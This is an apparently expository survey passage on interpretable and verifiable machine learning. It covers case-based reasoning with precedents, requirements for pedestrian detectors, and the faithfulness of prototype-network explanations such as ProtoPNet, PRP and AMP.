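Combinations of dimensions are harder to handle because the model treats each dimension as independent. In an example that van Woerkom and colleagues quote, rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. The model may force the wrong answer in such a case.

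In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) describe each case by yes-or-no tests from a decision tree, such as "aged 21 or under", instead of using fixed directions. A more specific case can then override a more general one, so "rain and heat" could be an exception to "rain". The a fortiori guarantee no longer holds, since one more fact can reverse the outcome. On COMPAS data, their method was 66.3% accurate, compared with 67.5% for ordinary decision trees.

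The rule can't apply to raw images, because a brighter pixel in the same place may count towards a 7 in one image and against it in another. It could apply to components that a network has already detected. In a network that ends in a weighted sum of part scores, like ProtoPNet, a higher part score always favours whichever of two classes gives it the larger weight. If every part score in a new image favours the first class at least as much as in a reference case, the first class must lead the second by at least as much. This covers only the last step of the network, and with hundreds of part scores, a new image would rarely meet the condition on all of them.

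### A training label is not a ruling

A judge decides a legal case after hearing both sides, and other courts can correct the decision. The label "left the company" only records what a customer did, and nobody decided that similar customers ought to leave. Van Woerkom and colleagues note that training examples fit Horty's result model but not his reason model. A label comes without a stated reason, so every feature of the earlier case that favoured its outcome has to be treated as part of the justification.

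*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formally models some of the ways courts also deal with conflicts between precedents: a higher court binds a lower one, a later decision can overrule an earlier one, and a decision made in ignorance of a binding precedent doesn't bind. But a classifier's training examples usually have no rank, and a newer label doesn't overrule an older one.

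One response is to remove the cases that cause the most conflict. To make the rest consistent, Prakken and Ratsma had to remove 11.4% of the Churn cases and 3.2% of the Admission cases. But this approach would delete the accurate record of the man with 11 prior offences who didn't reoffend. It seems better to keep such cases and show the conflict as a warning. On Churn, the best classifier had a weighted F1 score of 0.891 for cases without conflict and 0.722 for cases with it.

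The objection is weaker when the cases are decisions. If a program gives one person a higher risk score than another who is at least as risky on every dimension, someone should have to explain why. *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) tests the consistency of COMPAS's own risk scores and supervision recommendations, instead of what people did later. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), extends the theory and includes a case study of COMPAS.

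### Precedents for judging content

Online community moderators also make decisions that can serve as precedents. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared using past decisions with using written rules. Their procedure has three steps.

1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks which of them apply as precedents.
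3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

Ninety-five people from five groups took part. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of crowd workers rated how toxic posts were. Accuracy meant agreement with the group's recorded decisions. In four of the five groups, precedents raised accuracy over written rules by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for language models. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, neither gain was statistically significant.

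The third step mattered. Participants also made their own decision after reviewing the cases, without having to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups that had benefited, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on written rules. In AmItheAsshole, however, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts may explain the difference.

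The precedents came from the same records as the correct answers, so they could convey a community's habits that its written rules leave out. That is a good reason to use them, but it also gave them an advantage in this test. The procedure doesn't use factor directions. Participants marked whether a precedent applied without saying which differences mattered, so the gains support following similar decisions but don't test the a fortiori rule.

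## Can each component be tied to a written requirement?

In Chen and Zhang's study, most groups of moderators did better with precedents than with written rules. The engineers of a self-driving car still need written rules, because someone has to check the car against them before it goes on the road. These rules, called requirements, can be conditions on the input, such as "A pedestrian has a head, a torso and legs", or conditions on the system, such as "The car detects pedestrians at 50 metres".

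In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derive requirements for the object detector from a requirement on the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The detector must therefore identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. It may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame out of five, and must locate each one to within 50 centimetres. An occasional miss does no harm because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The 50 metres are meant to allow a comfortable stop from 60 km/h, slowing by 20 km/h every second. Braking steadily at that rate takes three seconds and 25 metres, so the figure seems to include a generous margin.

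A comparison with a reference type directly addresses only the condition on the input. It can show that a figure in one image matches on the head and torso and deviates on the legs, but not how often the detector misses people at 50 metres. Measuring that requires counting errors over many images, and engineers also need a condition on the input to decide who counts as a pedestrian. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) makes the point that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" needs more detail: which characteristics make a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many errors in a row are tolerable.

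### What is a pedestrian?

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers can specify completely what each piece of safety software must do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, doubt that anyone can do this for recognising pedestrians. A complete definition would be a condition that is both sufficient (everything that meets it is a pedestrian) and necessary (every pedestrian meets it). If $F(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, then

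$$x \text{ meets } C_{\text{suf}} \Rightarrow F(x) = \text{yes}, \qquad F(x) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow x \text{ meets } C_{\text{nec}}.$$

Their example of a sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing. A person in a wheelchair fails it, as does someone whose head is behind a parked van. A child in a dragon costume, with a tail and no visible arms, may fail it too. Their example of a necessary condition is a height of less than eight feet (2.4 metres), but a dustbin also meets it.

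If we drop the standing posture from the sufficient condition to include the wheelchair user, the head to include the half-hidden person and the human outline to include the child, the remaining description fits the dustbin fairly well. Even the original conditions hold only "with high likelihood", as Salay and Czarnecki put it. A mannequin in a shop window has all the right parts, and a street performer on stilts may be taller than eight feet.

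Like members of Rosch and Mervis's furniture and fruit categories, a pedestrian can differ from the reference type and still belong to the category. For example, a wheelchair user will differ in posture if the reference type is based on standing adults.

### Writing down part of the definition

Salay and Czarnecki propose a *partial specification*, a constraint that every correct answer must satisfy but that doesn't settle every case. Their two conditions together leave some cases undecided, and the learned classifier decides those.

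| Object | Under eight feet? | All body parts, standing? | Answer that the specification demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Lamp post | no | no | not a pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | yes | no | none |
| Dustbin | yes | no | none |

The specification treats the wheelchair user and the dustbin alike, so it gives no protection in the cases where the classifier is most likely to need it.

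Other constraints don't require a definition of the class. An *invariant* is a change $g$ to the input that must not change the answer, so that $F(g(x)) = F(x)$. Examples include moving the image by one pixel and adding snow. Context can also help, since a figure inside a shop window is probably a mannequin. Engineers can use such constraints to find gaps in the training data, guide training, check the finished network and monitor its answers on the road.

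Salay and Czarnecki would first ask whether the task needs machine learning. Engineers can specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with suitable sensors, and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. Obstacle detection is insufficient only if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

They also estimate how much a specification helps by counting the standard's recommended methods that engineers could still use, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each. With a readable model and no specification, about half of the methods remain usable for both verification and testing. With a specification and an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A specification therefore matters for both, while a readable model matters mainly for verification. These figures count applicable methods and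 don't measure safety.

The proposal's main weakness is what Salay and Czarnecki call the *grounding problem*. Their sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", and nobody has a complete definition of those either. In practice, a program has to learn to detect each part from examples. Even if it finds each of the six parts 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it finds all six in only $0.95^6$, or 74%, of the people who have them.

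### Descriptions from books and photographs

Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, collected descriptions of pedestrians automatically. From Google's collection of digitised books they took words that often appear within four words of "pedestrian", and kept the 135 most closely related in meaning. They also ran an object detector and a program that describes relations between objects on 52,010 images from five datasets. The result is a list of short statements, such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and "pedestrian carrying umbrella". Some of the statements are wrong, such as "pedestrian has-a motorist".

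These statements describe features a pedestrian may have but doesn't need to have. They are useful for finding what a dataset lacks. Barzamini and colleagues looked for descriptions missing from CityPersons, a set of street photographs, and added 2,797 images that matched them. On test images, one detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections) rose from about 0.57 to 0.71, and a second detector's rose from about 0.38 to 0.60.

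Part of this gain was to be expected, because 395 of the 841 test images came from the added material, so the original detector had never trained on the kinds of picture that made up nearly half the test. But the researchers report that choosing images by description also beat "brute-force machine learning". Barzamini, Shahzad and Rahimi report in *A multi-level semantic web* that adding images of wheelchairs alone improved a detector. The same kind of list could be used to check a reference type. If "wheelchair" is on the list and no prototype matches it, that suggests the prototypes miss a group.

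### Rules about concepts inside the network

A rule such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" is hard to check on a detector that outputs only "person" or "car". In her Bamberg doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Schwalbe (2022) addresses this by looking for the concept of eyes inside the network. She attaches a small linear model to one layer and trains it on a few labelled images to mark where the eyes are, leaving the detector unchanged.

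She then evaluates the rule in *fuzzy logic*, where a statement can be partly true. In one common version, "if A then B" has the truth value $\min(1, 1 - a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. Suppose the small model assigns 0.9 to "there is an eye here" and the detector assigns only 0.2 to "there is an obstacle here". The rule's truth value is then 0.3, and a monitor could raise an alarm that the detector may have missed someone.

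Schwalbe reports that this check uncovered a substantial share of errors while the detector was running, and that it worked on detectors of realistic size. She also used such concept models to test whether a network's internal representation of a concept stays the same when the concept appears at a different size. An alarm doesn't show what caused it. The detector may have missed a person, the small model may have mistaken a headlamp for an eye, or the eye may be on a poster. And if a small model can find eyes in a layer, the layer contains information about eyes, but the detector may not use it.

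### Test images made from requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of requirement in one sentence: "If *precondition*, then the component shall *postcondition*." The precondition is a condition on the input, and the whole sentence is a condition on the system. In one example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. This requirement comes from a Virginia law against following too closely but is deliberately weaker than the law, so a network that violates it also breaks the law.

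The method has three steps.

1. A program labels the training images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in the same lane".
2. For each requirement, the researchers select the images that meet the precondition and fine-tune an image generator on them.
3. The generator produces new images for the precondition. The network under test processes them, and a program checks each output against the postcondition.

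The researchers tried this on 19 requirements for handwritten digits, portraits and simulated driving. According to separate classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms, 91.9% of the generated images met their preconditions. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. Where more than a tenth of the tests failed, the researchers inspected samples of the failures by hand and estimated false positive rates below 11.5%.

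That last figure gives false alarms as a share of all tests, not of the failures. One requirement was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Its false positive rate was 11.3%, yet all 30 failures the researchers inspected were false alarms, since each image showed a vehicle within 10 metres. The generator had apparently not learned the distance. When the researchers removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that was also a false alarm. I would therefore not count this requirement among the 17 as evidence of a fault.

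Other failures exposed a problem with the wording of the requirement. The network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the inspected images the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the requirement.

They also wrote four requirements for animals, which are sufficient conditions like the one for pedestrians. For example, if a single real animal has an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs, the network shall label it as some kind of insect. Three ImageNet classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of these tests. On the insect images that all three failed, the classifiers mostly gave labels for large flowers. One of these images shows a moth on a daisy. The requirement doesn't cover pictures like this, where two labels fit but the network must give only one.

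### Expert categories for defects in ceramic composites

*Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography of Aerospace SiC/SiC Composites* (Peña Corredor, Lesseur and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, unlike these, builds the written categories into the comparison that decides the classification. Manufacturers are considering SiC/SiC, a composite of silicon carbide fibres in a silicon carbide matrix, for aircraft engines. Experts currently inspect X-ray cross-sections of the material by eye. The researchers cut X-ray cross-sections of four laboratory specimens into patches of 64 × 64 pixels and labelled 4,184 of the patches as defective or not.

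The researchers first planned five prototypes: air, healthy matrix, pores, line-like defects, and pores mixed with lines. But the prototypes for air and healthy matrix converged and came to represent any patch of uniform brightness. Harmless patches at the edge of a part, where matrix meets air, were grouped with the defects. The researchers therefore added a sixth category, matrix with an air interface.

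An expert picked six typical patches, called anchors, for each category. For the defects, three of the six contained an edge and three didn't, so that the prototype would not represent edges as defects. Each prototype starts at the anchor closest to the average of its group. During training, an *anchor loss* penalises a prototype for moving away from the anchors, and a second penalty keeps it near its starting point. The anchor loss has the largest weight of any training term, at 2.0, compared with 0.1 for the term that rewards correct classification. The researchers report that adding the anchor loss did more than any other change to stop prototypes from merging.

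For a new patch, the network computes the squared distance $d_k^2$ to each prototype and scores each class $c$ as

$$s_c = \log \sum_{k \in c} e^{-d_k^2/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. Take $\tau = 1$ and these invented distances.

| Prototype | Class | $d^2$ | $e^{-d^2}$ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
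| Pores | defect | 0.5 | 0.607 | 41% |
| Mixed pores and lines | defect | 1.0 | 0.368 | 25% |
| Line-like defect | defect | 2.0 | 0.135 | 9% |
| Matrix with air interface | no defect | 1.5 | 0.223 | 15% |
| Healthy matrix | no defect | 2.5 | 0.082 | 6% |
| Air | no defect | 3.0 | 0.050 | 3% |

The probability of a defect is 76%, but "pores" contributes only 41 percentage points of that. A display that names only the closest category would make the patch look like a clearer case than it is.

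On 418 test patches, the prototype network did about as well overall as the ordinary network it was built on.

| Measure | Ordinary network | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| F1 | 0.945 | 0.939 |
| Sensitivity (share of defects found) | 0.967 | 0.914 |
| Missed defects, out of 152 | 5 | 13 |
| False alarms, out of 266 | 12 | 5 |

This loss consists of missed defects, which a review of positive results would not include. Peña Corredor and colleagues call the loss modest and argue that it is reasonable because an expert must review every positive result anyway, but a better defence is that the numbers are small and the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap. The two networks also rank patches almost equally well (an AUROC of 0.994 with prototypes and 0.993 without), so lowering the alarm threshold might catch some of the missed defects but cause more false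 alarms.

All the errors were on patches whose closest prototype was healthy matrix, matrix with air, pores or lines, mostly where these groups border each other. The researchers want experts to keep monitoring these borderline regions, but they don't set a threshold for referring a patch to an expert. Referring every patch in these four categories would be too much, since there are only six in total. One could instead refer every patch whose two class scores are close.

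The categories are also not yet written requirements. "Pores" names a kind of defect, but a requirement for accepting a part would limit how many pores it may have and where. Peña Corredor and colleagues suggest adding up the patches of each type across a part and setting such limits. That would work only if the network counts each type correctly, and they measured its accuracy only at distinguishing defective from non-defective.

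### When the component and the word come apart

With the merged prototypes, a display would still have printed "healthy matrix" beside a component that had come to represent "uniform brightness". Even in the final version, some of the patches closest to the prototype for line-like defects contained isolated pores.

Sometimes the labels are wrong. In the portrait data, the classifier for "wavy hair" was only 70.8% accurate. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten pictures where it or the classifier for glasses disagreed with the human labels, and found that four people had no wavy hair and one wore no glasses. Before blaming a component, an engineer should have several people label the same examples independently, because a component can't match a term more precisely than experts agree on its meaning. In the inspection of generated images, the assessors disagreed about the precondition in only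 1.7% of 300 cases. The composite experts, by contrast, agreed so poorly on where a line-like defect ends that the researchers labelled whole patches instead of outlining defects.

The next check is the component's error rate in each group that matters. A head detector might do well on average but badly on wheelchair users, and a small sample can't rule this out. If the detector makes no mistakes on 30 wheelchair users, its true error rate could still be 9.5%, because a detector with that error rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty ($0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$). With no mistakes on 300, the corresponding upper limit is about 1%.

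A component can also pass because it responds to something that usually accompanies the named feature. To detect this, an engineer can change one thing at a time. Covering the head in a photograph should lower the score for "head", and replacing the pavement behind the person should not change it. For the composites, the engineer could compare a patch that has a pore inside the material with one that has the same pore beside an edge, and check that the similarity to "pores" hardly changes.

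## Does the displayed match reflect what the model computed?

When ProtoPNet matches a patch of a new photograph with a patch of a training photograph, the two may not look alike to a person, the similarity score may not have come from the region in the box, and the prototype may not stand for one part of the bird. Researchers have found that each of these problems can occur even when the network computes its scores exactly as described, though a viewer will probably assume otherwise.

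### Alike to the network but not to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network treats two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested whether patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people, and whether the reverse holds.

In one experiment they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for a tiny change $\delta$ to the pixels that would move the match somewhere else. If $A$ is the set of grid cells where the prototype matched, $B$ the set of cells where they wanted it to match and $s_c$ the similarity score at cell $c$, the search maximises

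$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} s_c(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{c \in A} s_c(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad |\delta_i| \leq \tfrac{8}{255} \text{ for every } i.$$

Each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people don't notice. In one example, after such changes, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The network still named the species correctly, so a user who checked only the answer wouldn't have known that the match had moved.

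To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved. They also tried a standard defence, adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it.

| Encoder and training | Photographs with a movable match | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
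|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

The defence stops most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it lowers accuracy by about 20 points, which few users would accept. However, someone has to compute this kind of noise for a particular network, so it doesn't occur by accident.

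Their other experiment is more worrying for ordinary use because it involves only JPEG compression. They heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and left the rest alone, as might happen when data come from two sources. They then showed the network test photographs of those 100 species with and without compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but without compression the scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply, and other prototypes often replaced them as the best matches.

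With ResNet-18, overall accuracy fell from 80.2% to 44.8% when the 100 species whose training photographs had been compressed were tested on uncompressed ones. The test photographs of the other 100 species did not change, so accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen by about 71 points. The network had learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of the species, which a display of one bird's head beside another does not reveal.

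Compressing a random half of the training photographs, whatever the species, largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then 74.7% with compression and 76.3% without, and the scores became steadier, though not completely steady. But engineers can use this fix only if they have thought of compression. In the weld factory, the equivalent of compression might be a camera at one station that slightly blurs its pictures.

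### Why the box can be in the wrong place

ProtoPNet's display enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph, treating each cell as a square of 32 × 32 pixels. But the vector in a cell depends on many pixels outside that square. The region that can influence a cell is called its *receptive field*.

Each layer of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, computes a value from a small window of the layer before, often 3 × 3 values. After two such layers, a value depends on 5 × 5 pixels. From time to time the network also merges neighbouring values, which halves the width of the grid. One step on the grid then covers twice as many pixels, so every later layer widens the receptive field twice as fast. VGG-16 has 13 layers with 3 × 3 windows and five halvings, which give a width of

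$$1 + (4 + 8 + 24 + 48 + 96) + (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 212 \text{ pixels}.$$

The first bracket is the contribution of the 13 layers, and the second is the contribution of the halvings. A cell in the middle of the grid can therefore depend on about 90% of the photograph, while the enlarged grid attributes its score to 2%. Some pixels in a receptive field matter more than others, but we can't tell which from the cell's position alone.

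*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it. The paper compares enlargement with two methods that trace a similarity score back through the encoder to the pixels. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) adapts the relevance propagation used in PCX to start from the similarity score. Smoothgrads measures how the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, averaged over several noisy copies of the image.

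To test the methods, they masked the pixels each method rated most important, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained. If a method finds the right pixels, the similarity should fall quickly. The percentages below, converted from their results for test photographs, are the average share of similarity that remained, so lower is better. All the networks use ResNet-50.

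| Network and photographs | Enlarged grid | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |

For ProtoTree on birds, masking the pixels that the enlarged grid highlighted made almost no difference, so the display mostly highlighted the wrong place. The methods differ less on cropped birds, probably because the bird fills the picture, so even a badly placed box contains some relevant pixels.

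A misplaced box can make a network look biased when it isn't, for example by suggesting that it compares branches rather than birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5% of the highlighted area lay on the bird. With enlargement, this was true of 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%.

Some of these warnings were correct. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, PRP still placed 10.0% of the prototypes and 16.6% of the test patches on the background. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, earlier work by Srishti Gautam and others showed that enlargement can also cause the opposite error, hiding a network's reliance on something irrelevant, such as a watermark.

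A different test leaves the box alone and changes everything outside it. If the box contains all the pixels that matter, the score and the box should stay the same. Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues proposed this kind of benchmark for spatial misalignment in 2023, and Schlinge and colleagues adapted it. They add weak random noise outside the box and compute

$$\text{score change} = \frac{|s - s'|}{s}, \qquad \text{box change} = 1 - \frac{\text{area shared by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}},$$

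where $s$ and $s'$ are the scores before and after. If a box of 50 × 50 pixels moves 10 pixels to the side, the two boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 3,000, so the box change is 0.33. Schlinge and colleagues drew all their boxes with PRP and still got mixed results. In ProtoPNet, the location of the best match moved more than in PIP-Net, which they take to mean that ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to wider regions than PRP marks.

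PRP is therefore better than enlarging the grid, though still incomplete. It works on a network that is already trained, so I see little reason to keep using the enlarged grid.

### One prototype for a head and a wing

Even a correctly placed box shows only one match, and the same prototype may match a head in one photograph and a wing in the next. No single name fits such a prototype. To measure how consistent a prototype is, researchers use photographs with labelled body parts. They take the ten patches that match the prototype best and compute its *purity*, the share of those patches that show the most common part.

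*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists the average purity of several networks with ResNet-50 on the bird photographs: 0.13 for ProtoTree, 0.35 for ProtoPool, 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.63 for PIP-Net. It also proposes YoursProtoP, a method for splitting a mixed PIP-Net prototype in two.

1. A program links patches of the same prototype whose internal vectors are similar and looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with two clearly different groups is a candidate for splitting.
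2. A person, or the program itself, labels the patches as concept A, concept B or something else.
3. The method copies the prototype, including its weights in the final sum, and trains one copy on A and the other on B. The rest of the network is frozen at this stage.
4. It then resets the final weights of the two prototypes and trains them briefly.

Training can separate the copies because PIP-Net's softmax makes all the prototype scores for a patch add up to 1. A patch that scored 0.90 on the old prototype initially scores 0.47 on each copy. The loss for a patch of concept A is $-\log p_A$, where $p_A$ is the patch's score on the first copy. As $p_A$ rises from 0.47 to 0.95, the loss falls from 0.75 to 0.05, and the other copy's score can be at most 0.05. For patches that show neither concept, a further term pushes both scores down.

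On the bird dataset, splitting the ten prototypes that the program rated most mixed raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Splitting more prototypes may reduce accuracy, since accuracy fell on a synthetic dataset of cartoon birds as the number of splits grew.

Michalski and colleagues also asked 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets, to judge ten such prototypes and label their patches.

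| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be mixed | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Judged more consistent after splitting | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |

The first row shows that people see the problem, at least in prototypes chosen for having it. The second row is weaker evidence, because participants judged splits based on their own labels and saw no sham split for comparison. The low agreement on pets may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which the method could handle only by splitting them repeatedly. It also suggests that a prototype split to suit one person may still look mixed to another.

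### Ten prototypes for one feature

ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a species can all come to represent the head. The ten matches then look like separate pieces of evidence to a reader, even though they are the same evidence counted ten times.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *prototype collapse* and attributes it to neural collapse, a known effect of long training. Classes are easier to separate when the vectors within each class are close together, so training draws those vectors towards their average, and the prototypes move with them. Earlier methods penalise similar prototypes, but the pressure to classify correctly can outweigh this penalty.

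Their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes complete collapse impossible. It requires the prototypes $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of a class to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to each other:

$$u_j \cdot u_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = k \\ 0 & \text{if } j \neq k. \end{cases}$$

The prototypes in a collection must be unit vectors at right angles to each other, so the inner product of any two is 0. Mathematicians call the set of all such collections a Stiefel manifold. Two identical prototypes would have an inner product of 1, so a collection can't contain both. After every training step, the algorithm adjusts the prototypes so that they meet the condition again.

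The score of a class is $\sum_k \sigma_k \max_z (u_k \cdot z)^2$, where $z$ runs over the cells of the image and $\sigma_k \geq 0$ is the weight of prototype $k$. Training sets a prototype's weight to exactly zero if the prototype contributes little. AMP starts with ten prototypes per class, but after training most bird photographs activate three and most car photographs four.

Prototypes aren't meaningful just because they are perpendicular. For example, a cell could have the vector (3, 4), with two prototypes that each have a weight of 1.

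| Prototypes | Contribution of the first | Contribution of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 24.5 | 0.5 | 25 |

Both pairs are perpendicular and give the same total. An explanation based on the first pair would show two important parts, but one based on the second would show only one. Different weights only partly reduce this freedom, so Jia and colleagues add two penalties. One favours prototypes that respond in a small area, and the other penalises prototypes of the same class for responding in the same place. The penalties help separate the prototypes in space, but the training does not require them to correspond to "head" or "wing".

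The results below are for the bird photographs, and the accuracies are for ResNet-50. "Consistency" measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs. "Similarity after deletion" comes from a masking test like the one above, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Similarity after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 56.0 | 6.20 |
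| CBC | 86.0% | 69.0 | 3.92 |
| AMP without the perpendicular condition | 85.2% | 65.0 | 4.95 |
| AMP | 88.4% | 76.8 | 3.45 |

The condition accounts for much of the improvement, since removing it lowers performance more than removing any other part of the method. But these are the developers' own results, and the table doesn't measure redundancy. To assess redundancy, Jia and colleagues relied on 50 people, who rated AMP's parts as more diverse than those of ProtoPNet and another prototype network.

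I'm not fully convinced by their explanation. They call collapse "a geometric inevitability", but their argument describes a limit in which all patches of a class have the same vector. In that limit, perpendicular prototypes wouldn't help either, because the photograph would contain no distinct parts to find. If AMP finds distinct parts, either the collapse must be incomplete in practice, or requiring perpendicular prototypes must also change how the encoder learns.

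### Three designs under the same tests

Schlinge and colleagues measured all these faults in ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, using the five best-matching prototypes for each photograph. They give the results as charts, so only the rankings are clear.

| Fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores depend on details that people hardly notice | Change the whole image slightly and record how scores and locations move | PIP-Net was the steadiest. ProtoPool did better than ProtoPNet on both animal datasets. |
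| The box misses relevant pixels | Add noise outside the box | PIP-Net was best, followed by ProtoPNet. |
| One prototype covers several parts | Record which body parts fall inside its box across the test photographs | All three did badly, PIP-Net slightly less so. |
| Several prototypes cover one part | Measure how far apart their best matches are in the same photograph | PIP-Net was almost perfect. ProtoPNet was weak, and ProtoPool was similar. |
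| Prototypes show background | Measure how much of the highlighted area lies outside the bird | ProtoPNet was best and ProtoPool worst. |

PIP-Net leads on everything except background. It leads in the first row partly because it was trained on altered versions of the same patch. The alterations in the test were also mild. Schlinge and colleagues added random noise rather than noise crafted to mislead, and they compressed images to 90% quality, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20%. A good result here doesn't show that PIP-Net would pass the harsher tests.

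They also tried ProtoPNet's automatic removal of background prototypes. It deleted about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes but hardly changed how much background the remaining ones showed. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the scores do establish

People who favour built-in comparisons can reply that the classifier uses the similarity scores to make its decision, even if the pictures are flawed. This is true of ProtoPNet, and anyone with all the scores and weights can recompute its output. By contrast, deleting every prototype in PCX would not change the classifier's answers.

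The reply shows that readers can inspect the arithmetic after the encoder, but it doesn't show what the encoded components mean. In the stomach example, the network found a cell whose vector was close to the head prototype, and the score counted towards the species. Every number in the explanation was correct, but a reader would still have been wrong to think that the network had found a head there. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that if a person and a network find two patches alike for different reasons, the person would have to understand the encoder's vectors to follow the explanation, and she can't.

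Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that these networks are not really "explainable-by-design". I agree if the phrase means that a reader can understand a decision from the display alone. Still, the open arithmetic helps an engineer identify the prototypes that matter most for a decision and therefore need testing. PRP can then help show where a prototype matched, but not whether it responded to colour, shape or texture. To find that out, Meike Nauta and colleagues changed one of these properties at a time across the whole image and recorded how each prototype's score changed.

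### Do newer encoders help?

The experiments on crafted noise, compression and misplaced boxes date from 2021 and 2023 and used VGG and ResNet encoders, introduced in 2014 and 2015. Much of the later work still uses encoders of that generation. Schlinge and colleagues used ResNet-50 for all three designs and left transformers for later study. Jia and colleagues used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

The exception is Michalski and colleagues, who chose ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, because PIP-Net reaches a purity of 0.92 with it, compared with 0.63 with ResNet-50. (The 0.84 reported before splitting seems to apply only to the ten prototypes selected as most mixed.) A newer encoder can therefore make prototypes much more consistent, at least in this design, but participants still judged most of the selected prototypes to be mixed.

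Newer encoders seem less likely to fix misplaced boxes. ConvNeXt uses 7 × 7 windows instead of 3 × 3. In a standard vision transformer, every patch exchanges information with every other patch in each layer, so a cell can depend on the whole photograph from the first layer. Enlarging the grid is no safer with these encoders than with VGG-16.

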